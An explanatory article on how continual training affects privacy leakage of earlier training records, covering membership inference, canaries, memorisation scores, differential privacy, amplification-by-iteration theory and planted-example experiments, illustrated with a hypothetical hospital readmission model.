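# Catastrophic forgetting, continual learning and changing privacy risk in models trained on data streams

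## Continual learning, forgetting and how privacy leakage is measured

Continual learning trains one machine-learning model on a data stream, which arrives in successive batches or tasks, while trying to preserve the model's performance on earlier ones. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of accuracy on earlier tasks once the model trains on new ones. Neural networks can also retain details of individual training records, some of them confidential, and people with access to a model can sometimes detect those records or recover their contents. Later training changes how easily they can do so.

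Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to predict, from a patient's admission record, whether the patient will be readmitted within thirty days. Each month the hospital trains the existing network further on that month's records, then deletes the records. Anna, a patient in January, had an unusual course of influenza. By the end of December the network has been trained on eleven more batches, but its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were still derived from the ones her record helped set. Anyone who can establish that her record was in the January batch learns that she was in hospital that month.

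Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing is Everything* that a deployed model is usually a sequence of versions, because its operators keep updating it to take in new data, correct errors or honour deletion requests.

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues, 2025) describes three families of remedies for catastrophic forgetting. Regularisation methods penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Replay methods keep a buffer of earlier examples and mix them into later training. Expansion methods add new modules to the network for new tasks. According to the survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025), replay and expansion methods dominate for large language models because penalties are hard to tune at that size. *From Weights to Features* (2026) notes that strong constraints on change, meant to prevent forgetting,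 can leave a model unable to learn the new task at all.

### Losing a task and losing an example

Catastrophic forgetting affects a whole distribution. If the summer batches hold few influenza cases, the December network may do badly on influenza patients in general, and the hospital will notice the worse predictions. Privacy depends on whether an outsider can find traces of a single record, such as Anna's. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) distinguished the two in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, pointing out that a model can lose accuracy on a distribution while still carrying detectable traces of single examples from it, or keep the accuracy without the traces.

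Suppose, using invented figures, that Anna did return within thirty days. Networks trained on all the same batches without her record give her return a probability of 0.10, since patients like her seldom come back. The hospital's network gave it 0.95 in January, just after training on her record. By December, the network's accuracy on influenza patients has fallen from 90% to 60%, and it gives Anna's return a probability of 0.40. It now wrongly predicts that she won't return, so an accuracy test would count her as forgotten, like other influenza patients. But 0.40 is still four times the probability from networks that never saw her record, and an outsider who knows both figures can still tell that the hospital's network was trained on it.

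If the summer batches instead contain many influenza cases, accuracy on influenza patients stays at 90%. The model still forgets Anna's example, so her figure drops to 0.10 and nothing is left to detect.

Jagielski and colleagues gave a testable definition of example-level forgetting. A training algorithm (A, α, k)-forgets an example if, k steps (weight updates) after the algorithm last used it, the privacy attack A succeeds at a rate no higher than α. If A guesses whether a record was in the training data, and α is 50% accuracy, then the algorithm has forgotten the record once A does no better than random guessing.

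To measure the decay, experimenters train one model on ordinary data and a second on the same data plus a few extra examples. They then continue training both models on ordinary data alone, running the attack at intervals to see whether it can still distinguish the two.

The definition specifies an attack, so a result holds only for that attack, and a better attack may find a record that the first one missed. Jagielski and colleagues accept that such experiments cannot prove that forgetting happened. An example that the model never memorised counts as forgotten at k = 0, so the informative cases are records that an attack can detect at the start. The count k runs from the last use of the record, so it restarts if a replay buffer brings Anna's record back in June.

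### Membership inference and how to score it

Most of these studies use membership inference, an attack that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) describe as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker can query the model and has to guess which kind of record it received.

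The simplest attack labels every record with a low loss, the measure of error that training reduces, as a member of the training set. It can mistake easy cases for members. Any competent hospital model will have a low loss on a healthy thirty-year-old with a broken wrist, whether or not it trained on her record. Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and it was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most accurate, only 48% were members.

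Reference models correct for easy and hard cases. The attacker trains them in the same way as the target model, and they show how a record scores when it is absent from the training data. In the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues, the attacker trains many reference models, half with the record and half without, fits a bell curve to the scores of each half, and computes

Λ = p(observed score | trained with the record) / p(observed score | trained without it).

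A large Λ suggests membership. A version that needs less computation skips the models trained on the record and measures how unusual the target's score would be among models trained without it. For Anna, the attacker first converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which makes the distribution of scores roughly bell-shaped. A probability of 0.40 becomes −0.41 and 0.10 becomes −2.20. If the reference networks' scores have a mean of −2.20 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the December network's score is 3.6 standard deviations above that mean. A network trained without Anna's record would score that high by chance about once in 6,000 tries.

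How well this works depends on how closely the reference matches the target. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran an official training stage of 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), inserting one document chosen at random from each matched pair. The institute's own run, identical except for the inserted documents, served as the reference.

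The overall score was the AUC, the probability that a random member ranks above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. With this nearly perfect reference, which no real attacker would have, the AUC reached 0.767. A reference that had seen the training data in a different order kept 92% of that advantage over chance. Attacks without a reference stayed within 0.07 of chance. So a weak result from an attack without a reference is poor evidence that a model has forgotten anything.

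Banaei and colleagues' attack had an AUC of 0.767, but it caught only 3.8% of members when they set a single threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. Average accuracy can also hide how serious an attack is. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everybody else, which is a serious breach for the users it identifies. The other is useless because it is right only 50.05% of the time about any given user. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate, and many later studies do, often at 1%.

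Even that figure misleads if readers ignore how rare members may be. Suppose an attacker holds 100,000 candidate records, of which 1,000 were in the training data, and has an attack with a 10% true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. The attack flags 100 members and 990 non-members, so only about 9% of the flagged records are members. If half of the candidates had been members, about 91% of the same attack's flags would have been correct. With the original 1,000 members, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 10% of members would raise the share of correct flags to about half. This share is what matters to a patient flagged as having been in the data, and Banaei and colleagues report it for stated proportions of members, alongside the true-positive and false-positive rates.

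Their experiment also distinguishes detecting training on a single document from detecting training on a collection. Pooling evidence from 13 matched pairs was enough to give an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at the 5% significance level. In the hospital example, it may be far easier to show that the network was trained on January's records than that it was trained on Anna's.

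### Canaries and memorisation scores

Membership inference can detect a training record even when extracting it from the model is impractical. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA against language models of up to a billion parameters and then tried to extract the samples it ranked highest. In a model with 140 million parameters, 713 of the top 1,000 were real members. None could be extracted in practice, since the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of appearing once. A claim that a model has forgotten a record should therefore specify whether the record can no longer be extracted or no longer be detected.

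For models that generate text, experimenters often use canaries, artificial examples that they plant in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the method along with a measure called exposure. The experimenter picks a secret at random from a known set of candidates, plants it, trains the model, and then ranks all the candidates by how probable the model makes them. With N candidates,

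exposure = log₂(N) − log₂(rank of the planted secret).

In one test, researchers planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a small collection of financial news. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so the highest possible exposure is log₂(10⁹), or about 30. The planted number ranked first. The trained model needed 14.63 bits to encode the sentence, compared with 18.56 for the runner-up, which differed by one digit. If the secret had ranked thousandth, its exposure would have been about 20, and at the middle of the list it would have been 1. Each one-point drop in exposure doubles the rank, so if exposure fell from 10 to 2 during later training, someone guessing down the list would need 256 times as many guesses to reach the secret.

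*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) shows that a model with no memory of its canaries gives them a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, so exposure that has decayed to 1 has decayed completely. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that the maximum exposure depends on the size of the candidate set, so raw values can't be compared between studies without checking the candidate sets. Canaries are also unusual by design. A random number resembles nothing else in the data, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the most exposed records but a poor one for a typical admission.

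Real records need a different measure. Feldman proposed one in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019): a learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the model predicts it after training with the example and would be unlikely to do so after training without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, write the score of example i in dataset S, with label y and training algorithm A, as

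mem(A, S, i) = Pr[correct on i after training on S] − Pr[correct on i after training on S without i],

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. If networks with Anna's record predict her return 95% of the time and networks without it 20% of the time, her score is 0.75. The broken wrist might go from 95% to 97% and score 0.02.

Computing the score directly would take a separate set of training runs for every example, millions in all for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for each example compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more, and the high-scoring examples were a mix of atypical and mislabelled images. Feldman and Zhang distinguish their score from another sense of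 "forgetting" in the literature, in which a model classifies an example correctly at one point in training and wrongly later.

The memorisation score is hard to compute for a data stream. Removing one early record changes everything the network learns afterwards, so the number of training histories to compare grows very quickly. Kozal and colleagues instead compute scores on the whole dataset at once, then follow the high-scoring examples as a model trains on the data in sequence. They warn that a model may memorise different examples when the data comes in batches than when it sees all the data together.

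### Differential privacy

All the measures so far are tests, and a test can miss something. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on the training procedure itself. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

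Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M is the whole training run and its outcome is the trained model. A small ε means the run would have produced much the same models with or without the record, and δ is a small allowance for this guarantee to fail.

To apply this to membership inference, let S be the set of all models that would lead an attacker to declare Anna a member. The probability on the left, with her record in the data, is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate. If δ is negligible, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most 2.7% of members when ε = 1 and at most 20% when ε = 3.

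This differential privacy guarantee is a much stronger requirement than forgetting. It must hold against every attack, including ones nobody has invented, and at k = 0, immediately after training on the record. But it covers only one record at a time. A patient with four admissions contributes four records, so when δ = 0, the ε for the patient as a whole is four times the ε for a single record.

The usual way to train a network under this limit is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training in small steps. An ordinary step takes a random group of records, computes each record's gradient (the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the loss on that record), and moves the weights along the average. Abadi and colleagues first clip each gradient to a maximum length C, which limits how far any one patient can move the weights. They then add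 Gaussian noise, in proportion to C, to the sum of the clipped gradients before averaging and taking the step. An accounting method adds up the privacy loss over the whole run. With 1% of the records in each step, noise with a standard deviation of 4C, and 10,000 steps, their accounting gives ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier method for the same training.

The noise also obscures what the network is supposed to learn. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that DP-SGD often degrades performance significantly and is highly sensitive to settings such as the clipping length and the amount of noise.

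Canaries can test such a guarantee empirically. Jagielski derives that a median exposure of E implies an ε of at least ln 2 × (E − 1), so a median of 4 implies an ε of at least about 2.1. The experimenter has to allow for sampling error and, if the training data contains several copies of each canary, divide this lower bound by the number of copies.

### Three observers

How much of Anna's record remains detectable depends on what the observer can access. A final-model observer, such as an insurer allowed to query the December network, sees only the latest version. Later training is most likely to hinder this kind of observer. Jagielski and colleagues studied this case, releasing the model only at the end of training. Their observer is strong, though. In their experiments on photographs, the attack adjusts its scores using a copy of the model saved just before the sensitive examples were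 added to training, which few outsiders would have.

A snapshot observer has several successive versions of the model. For example, a research partner who saved the hospital's network every month can compare the January copy with the one from the previous December, and the difference comes from January's records. Nothing the hospital does later changes those two files.

Fu and colleagues argue that this kind of access is realistic. OpenAI has offered dated versions of its models that users can query separately, and the deployment platform H2O MLOps lets operators run several versions at once. The researchers describe a user of an online service who falls ill, sends it health questions that go into the next updates, recovers, and later asks the operator to remove the questions. An attacker who can query each version but sees only its output probabilities might work out when the illness began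 and ended. Even this attacker cannot detect changes that come and go between two available versions.

A fine-tuning observer holds the weights and can train the model further before querying it. If the hospital published the December network, anyone could train it on other influenza records and then check whether its response to Anna's record changed more than expected. Hayes and colleagues note that such attacks on large language models have so far often done no better than random guessing, and that the new data they introduce makes their results harder to interpret. The hospital can deny this observer access by keeping the weights private and only answering queries, but it cannot take the weights back after publishing them.

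## Theory: when further training erases an example and when it does not

If two versions of the hospital's training run were identical except that one used Anna's record in January and the other used a different record, the two networks' weights would differ slightly just after that step. A final-model observer could tell in December which run took place only if the difference had survived eleven months of further training. Later steps may shrink or widen the difference, and they may add randomness that hides it. In simple models of training, theorists can calculate how the difference changes and how well the randomness hides it.

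### Privacy amplification by iteration

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, proved that further training can protect the records a model used earlier. They studied noisy gradient descent that uses each of n records once, one per step, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the gradient at every step. Their proof requires the loss to be convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one, and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually. Each record's gradient must have length at most L, and the step size η must be small enough for the curvature of the loss. The intermediate weights must stay hidden, but the order of the records can be public.

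Feldman and colleagues measure leakage with the Rényi divergence. For two distributions P and Q over possible final models, and an order α greater than 1, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^α].

The Rényi divergence of order α between two distributions is zero when they are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. A higher α gives more weight to rare outcomes that would reveal a record's presence in the training data. For two Gaussians with the same covariance S, whose means differ by Δ, the divergence is (α/2)·ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ. If swapping one record never produces a divergence above ρ, the training run is (ε, δ)-differentially private for that record with ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

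For the record used at step t of n, the bound is

D_α ≤ 2αL² / (σ²(n + 1 − t)).

The bound on privacy loss is 2αL²/σ² for the last record and 1/n of that for the first. Swapping the record at step t moves the weights by at most 2ηL. On a smooth convex loss, taking the same gradient step from two different sets of weights never moves them further apart, so the gap can't grow afterwards, and every step adds fresh noise. The proof divides the gap into n + 1 − t equal pieces and uses the noise from each remaining step to hide one piece. The privacy loss from each piece is proportional to the square of its size, so splitting the gap into ten pieces cuts the total loss to a tenth. This reduction disappears if an observer sees the weights right after step t, because the noise from that single step then has to hide the whole gap.

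With L = 1, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the best choice of α, ε is about 2.5 for the last record and about 0.24 for a record followed by 99 more steps. The divergence falls a hundredfold but ε only about tenfold, because ε is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. An attack with a 1% false-positive rate could identify about 12% of members in the first case and 1.3% in the second.

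The decay is much faster if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Each step then pulls the two runs closer together by a constant factor, and *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) shows that the bound improves exponentially with the number of steps. These results can be applied by finishing training on public records, since those later steps protect the private records used earlier. For a model with d weights, Feldman and colleagues need roughly d public records to make the extra error from privacy comparable to ordinary sampling error. In the strongly convex case, a number of extra steps proportional to log d is enough.

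A single formula covers both cases. Let Δ be the size of the gap that the record creates, s the standard deviation of the noise that each step adds to the weights, and c the largest factor by which a gradient step can stretch the gap. Repeating the argument for a general c gives, after k further steps,

D_α ≤ (αΔ²/2s²) / (1 + c⁻² + c⁻⁴ + … + c⁻²ᵏ).

When c = 1, the denominator is k + 1, which is the convex result. When c is below 1, the denominator grows exponentially. On a non-convex loss, c can be above 1, and then the denominator never exceeds 1/(1 − c⁻²), so the bound levels off. With c = 1.1, it never falls below about 17% of its starting value. The argument for convex losses therefore no longer proves that the record fades, though the record may still become undetectable, because the bound is only an upper limit.

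The protection applies to the final weights and doesn't always extend to the average of the weights over the run, which people often release instead in convex optimisation. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives an example in which the weights stay near their starting point until a later step resets them to zero. The final weights then contain only fresh noise, but the average still includes all the early weights.

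### How random data can hide an example

Few developers add noise to training on purpose. Jagielski and colleagues showed that the random choice of later data can do the same job, in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The task is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, using gradient descent on the squared error. Each step moves the estimate θ a fraction η of the way towards a new example x:

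θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηx.

(Jagielski and colleagues define the step size differently, so their formulas have 2η where these have η.)

Two runs start from the same estimate. One takes its first step on an example v and the other on −v, so their estimates differ by 2ηv. Both then take k steps on random examples that the observer doesn't know. Each of these steps multiplies the gap between their expected estimates by 1 − η, so the final gap is 2η(1 − η)ᵏv.

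The random examples also scatter each final estimate around its expected value. The most recent example contributes a covariance of η²Σ, the one before it η²(1 − η)²Σ, and so on back to the first. Writing q for (1 − η)², the total is

η²Σ · (1 + q + … + qᵏ⁻¹) = η²Σ · (1 − qᵏ)/(1 − q).

Both final distributions are Gaussian with this covariance, so the formula for Gaussians gives the exact divergence:

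D_α = 2α · vᵀΣ⁻¹v · qᵏ(1 − q)/(1 − qᵏ).

Jagielski and colleagues state a simpler bound. Each of the k terms in 1 + q + … + qᵏ⁻¹ is larger than qᵏ, so the fraction at the end is less than 1/k, and therefore

D_α ≤ (2α/k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

In units of α·vᵀΣ⁻¹v, with η = 0.1, the exact value is about 0.053 at k = 10 and the bound is 0.2. At k = 50, the bound is 0.04 but the exact value is about 0.00001, roughly 4,000 times smaller. The bound is loose here because it has to hold for every step size, and it is nearly exact for very small ones. At any fixed step size, forgetting in this problem is eventually exponential.

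Unusual examples take longer to fade because of the factor vᵀΣ⁻¹v. If the data are centred on zero, this factor is the square of v's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 1 for an ordinary example one standard deviation out and 9 for an unusual example three standard deviations out, so the unusual example's divergence is nine times as large after any number of steps. Both divergences decay at the same rate, and with η = 0.1 the unusual example needs about 20 steps to reach the level the ordinary one reaches in 10.

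Forgetting fails when the later data don't vary at all in the direction of v. For example, if a field on the hospital's form is blank for every patient except Anna, later records add no randomness to whatever her entry changed, and in this model even a tiny remaining difference would identify her. Jagielski and colleagues remark instead that forgetting never happens when vᵀΣ⁻¹v = 0, but this looks like a slip, because the theorem then gives a divergence of zero from the start.

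The Gaussian assumption also can't be verified for real data. Jagielski and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation of their measurements in neural networks, where unusual and repeated examples faded more slowly, and don't claim it as a guarantee.

### Examples that training never forgets

The calculation above assumes that the observer doesn't know the later data. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that an observer who knows every other record, and the order in which training used them, can always detect the example in this problem. The observer replays the run twice, once with the example and once without, and checks which result matches the released model. After k steps, the gap between the two results is (1 − η)ᵏ times its original size, so it becomes tiny but never reaches zero. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. With η = 0.1, the gap would be lost to rounding in ordinary 64-bit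 arithmetic after about 350 steps.

They tried the replay attack on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using a fixed batch order. Their paper gives two accounts of the result. The main text describes a logistic regression model and an attack that was still 97% accurate 95 epochs (passes through the data) after the example's last use, and attributes the remaining 3% to small random differences in GPU calculations. The figure's caption describes a neural network and an attack that was still perfect after 45 epochs. In both accounts, the replay attack hardly weakened, while an observer without the data and their order became steadily less able to detect the example.

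A hospital's staff might be able to replay its training run, but few outsiders could. When developers publish a model's training data and the order in which it was used, anyone with enough computing power could come close to replaying the run. Banaei and colleagues similarly reran a stage of OLMo's training to measure the effect of individual documents.

The second counterexample, which does not require knowledge of the later data, uses k-means. This method sorts points into a fixed number of clusters by assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre and then moving each centre to the average of its points. Jagielski and colleagues took points on a line from three groups, centred at −1, 0.03 and 1, but allowed only two clusters, so the middle group had to share a cluster with one of its neighbours.

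The first batch contains ten points from each outer group, which puts the centres near −1 and 1 and the boundary between them near 0. When 100 points from each of the three groups then arrive, most of the middle group falls to the right of the boundary and joins the right-hand cluster. If the first batch also contains an outlier at −0.01, the outlier joins the left-hand cluster and moves its centre from −1 to about −0.91. This moves the boundary to about 0.045, so most of the middle group falls on the left instead. The middle group pulls the centre of whichever cluster it joins towards itself, so more data reinforce the assignment.

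Over 200 trials, an attack using the final clusters determined whether the outlier had been present with 97% accuracy. It had no false positives, and its few errors came from trials in which the middle group went to the right by chance despite the outlier. Jagielski and colleagues built this case by hand, and they note that differential privacy would prevent the attack by randomising the clustering. But the case shows that a small early difference can become permanent in a non-convex problem. If something similar happened to the hospital's network, eleven months of training on new patients wouldn't hide Anna's record.

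### Guarantees for the final model

The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes that an observer sees the weights after every step, so its ε keeps growing for as long as training uses the same records. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) shows that the privacy loss eventually stops growing if the observer sees only the final weights, the loss function is smooth and convex, and the weights are confined to a bounded region. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024) derives bounds that also level off for f-DP, a version of differential privacy that tracks an attack's whole trade-off between missed members and false alarms. Both results concern records that training keeps reusing. The hospital used Anna's record only in January, so with a convex loss function her leakage would keep falling instead of levelling off.

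Neural networks have non-convex losses. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) replaced the convexity assumption with a bounded region for the weights, but its bound relies heavily on each step using a random subset of the data. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) obtained a bound that levels off even when every step uses all the data. After each step, training moves any weights that have left the region back inside it, so the weights from two runs can never be further apart than the region's diameter. Noise in the last steps can then hide the remaining gap. The bound also requires the gradient to change without sudden jumps (Hölder continuity). The leakage takes longer to level off than in the convex case, and it levels off at a higher value.

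*Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) analyses noisy training that continues under similar conditions after a record is removed. The divergence between the resulting model and one that never used the record falls exponentially to a floor. The floor arises because the first model has had extra training and the second hasn't, so it isn't necessarily a trace of the record. The number of steps needed to reach a given divergence grows with the logarithm of the record's own privacy loss, which depends on the lengths of its gradients during training. That matches the mean-estimation problem, where an example with nine times the initial divergence needed only about ten more steps. Sepahvand and colleagues found that this privacy loss also predicted how long forgetting took in training without added noise.

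A general guarantee is impossible without some such conditions. In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) constructed a loss whose gradient measures, at each step, the evidence in the current weights that the record was present, and stores a running total of that evidence in the next set of weights. The final model therefore leaks exactly as much as all the intermediate models together. Chien and Li point out that this doesn't contradict their theorem, because Annamalai's loss lacks the continuity the theorem requires.

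In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) studied a case closer to Anna's, in which the record affects only the first step. They chose a loss whose later gradients take one of two extreme values, depending on which side of a threshold the weights are on. The threshold is halfway between where the weights would be, on average, with and without the record. As in the k-means example, the first step influences all the later ones.

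Cebere and colleagues simulated 25 steps with different batch sizes and amounts of noise. When the batch was large relative to the noise, the record was as detectable at the end as after the first step. With smaller batches, the leakage fell at first but then levelled off above zero, whereas on a convex loss it would have kept falling. Chien and Li's theorem does not cover this construction either, because its gradient jumps at the threshold. Cebere and colleagues doubt that a real training example could influence later gradients as effectively.

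They also found that hiding the intermediate models gives no protection to a record that is used in every step. If the record always pushes the weights in the same direction, the final weights contain the sum of all the pushes, and an attacker would learn nothing more from the intermediate models. In continual learning, a replay buffer that included Anna's record in every batch could remove the privacy benefit of later training in this way.

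### What happens in real networks

Where proofs are missing, researchers have turned to estimates and audits. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, solved the case of a linear loss exactly. If the record takes part in each of T steps with probability p, and the clipping length is 1, the observer has to distinguish

Binomial(T, p) + N(0, σ²T) from N(0, σ²T).

The first term counts how many times training used the record, and the rest is the accumulated noise. No one trains a neural network with a linear loss, but Steinke and colleagues suggest using the formula's ε as a rough forecast for real networks. They compared it with audits, which attack trained models to find a lower limit on the true ε. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 on a set of conversations, the standard analysis gave an ε of 8, the linear formula gave 6.0, and the audit gave a lower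 limit of 2.1. Audits of image classifiers also gave values below the forecast, though Steinke and colleagues constructed artificial cases in which the forecast was too low.

Other audits have come much closer to the proven limit. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite audits that certify an ε within about 30% of that limit, and report nearly tight results even for observers who see only the final model. Annamalai notes that earlier audits of the final model came this close when every training step used all the data, so these results are weak evidence about a record that was used briefly and then dropped.

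A low audit result is weak evidence too. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious-looking examples during training, without changing the proven ε. Existing audits, which rely on planted outliers, then gave ε estimates close to zero. Modi and colleagues conclude that either the true leakage is much lower than the theory implies or the audits miss some of it.

Most of the assumptions in the proofs don't hold for real networks. Their losses aren't convex, and developers usually train them without added noise. Cebere and colleagues call it unrealistic to confine a large network's weights to a bounded region, or to shrink them enough at each step to have the same effect. Chien and Li don't claim that neural networks in general have gradients without sudden jumps, and they tested this only on a small two-layer network. Even for networks that meet the condition, the constants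 in the bound become large because the analysis treats all the weights as a single vector. The convex results don't strictly cover DP-SGD either, since Chien and Li could not show that a step with clipped gradients never moves two runs further apart. If the hospital releases monthly snapshots, the intermediate models are also no longer hidden.

So even if the hospital trains with DP-SGD, the ε it can prove for Anna's record in December is generally the same as at the end of January. Later training on other patients' records can't increase ε and may make her record much harder to detect, but for a deep network the hospital can't yet prove how much harder.

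## Planted examples in image, speech and small language models

Researchers can measure how quickly a deep network forgets a record even when they can't prove a limit. Jagielski and colleagues did this in 2022 by planting examples in the training data of an image classifier, a speech recogniser and a language model. The planted examples became harder to detect in all three models, but how quickly this happened depended heavily on the examples and on how often the model had seen them.

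### Two ways to plant an example

Jagielski and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with the planted examples and one without. They planted the examples in two ways, which they call POISON and INJECT.

In POISON, the examples are in the training set from the start, and the model trains on them in every pass until the experimenter removes them. This imitates a developer pretraining a model with many passes over data that contains sensitive records, then fine-tuning it on different data.

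With INJECT, the model trains on ordinary data up to a chosen step, then on the planted examples, and then on ordinary data again. This suits very large datasets, which developers go through only once or a few times. Shuffling such a dataset could put an example near the beginning or end of training, so the experimenter chooses the step instead.

On ImageNet, the model forgot examples at roughly the same rate whether it trained on them ten times at one point in training or once per epoch for ten epochs.

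### How fast the examples faded

The image classifier, a standard ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs of about 5,000 steps each. At epoch 50, Jagielski and colleagues injected one batch of photographs, repeated ten times. The two models had been identical until then, so at first the attack was always right. Ten epochs later, its precision, the share of flagged photographs that were members, had fallen to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

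They measured precision at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of non-members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a precision of 65% means that the attack caught about 19% of members. The attack was weak, but still better than chance after 50,000 further steps.

For speech, the experimenters used LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading English aloud. The canaries were 320 strings of random words read out by a text-to-speech program. Canaries that appeared 20 times in the training set had an average exposure of 14.0 when they were removed at step 50,000. After 10,000 more steps, their exposure was 5.6, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, it was about 2, slightly above that of canaries the model was not trained on.

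The language model had 110 million parameters and made one pass over C4, a large collection of web text. The canaries were random tokens, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. Their exposure reached only about 2, which puts a canary a quarter of the way down the list of candidates, and returned to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps. Because the model had only weakly memorized the canaries, this experiment is weak evidence about how language models forget text they have learned well.

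### What slows forgetting

Repetition had the clearest effect. The attack's precision took roughly 20,000 steps to fall below 70% for photographs that the ImageNet model was trained on ten times, but was already below 70% after 200 steps for photographs it was trained on once. In the speech and language models, frequently repeated canaries also started with higher exposure, which took longer to fall to any given level.

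Models forgot difficult photographs, on which a fully trained model still has a high loss, more slowly than easy ones. This fits the theorem for mean estimation, in which unusual examples also took more steps to forget. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, tracked individual images through 400 epochs of training and likewise found the hard-to-learn ones most exposed. The risk to those images was largely determined early in training. However, their models trained on the same images throughout, so the result concerns how models memorise examples, not how they forget them.

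The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affected how quickly the model forgot. The ImageNet run cut the rate to a tenth of its value at epoch 60. Photographs injected just before the cut stayed detectable for much longer, and the attack still had high precision 14,000 steps after an injection at epoch 59. The model had taken a large step on those photographs and only small steps on later data, so the later data could do less to overwrite them. The model forgot photographs injected just after the cut unusually fast, which Jagielski and colleagues found more surprising. They suggest that the network was less stable for a while after the change. Forgetting was back to its normal speed by epoch 62.

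Network size had little effect on forgetting, except that the largest network tested forgot difficult photographs more slowly. Changing the learning rate for the whole run also had little effect, presumably because it changed the step with the planted examples and the later steps equally.

The ImageNet experiment also confirmed that accuracy is a poor guide to privacy. After 20,000 steps, the attack's precision on photographs the model had seen ten times was still about 70%, even though the model's accuracy on them had stopped falling, as if it had completely forgotten them.

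### Forgetting exact text

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) used a simpler test to measure forgetting in language models. They counted a word as memorised if it was the model's first choice given the words before it. Midway through training a model on Wikipedia articles, they trained it once on a batch of text it hadn't seen, then returned to the articles and tracked how many words of the batch it still predicted.

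The share of correct words fell quickly at first and then levelled off at what Tirumala and colleagues call the forgetting baseline. The baseline was higher in larger models and hardly depended on when the batch appeared in training. Training on the batch several times in a row raised the baseline by around a hundredth, while spreading the repeats out made almost no difference. They concluded that larger models forget less and may therefore retain more sensitive information.

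That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurement. The baseline includes every word the model would have predicted correctly without seeing the batch, and larger models also predict more words correctly in unfamiliar text. In many of the experiments, forgetting also continued after the curve flattened, as the model kept losing confidence in the batch's text even though its top predictions had stopped changing.

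*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints. It looked at passages that the finished models could continue word for word for 32 tokens. At each checkpoint, it simulated a training step and calculated whether the other data in that step pushed the model towards a memorised passage or away from it. Among models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the push away was weaker in larger models, which is consistent with the finding by Tirumala and colleagues (2022) that larger models forget less. Unlike the 2022 study, it did not find that larger models memorise faster.

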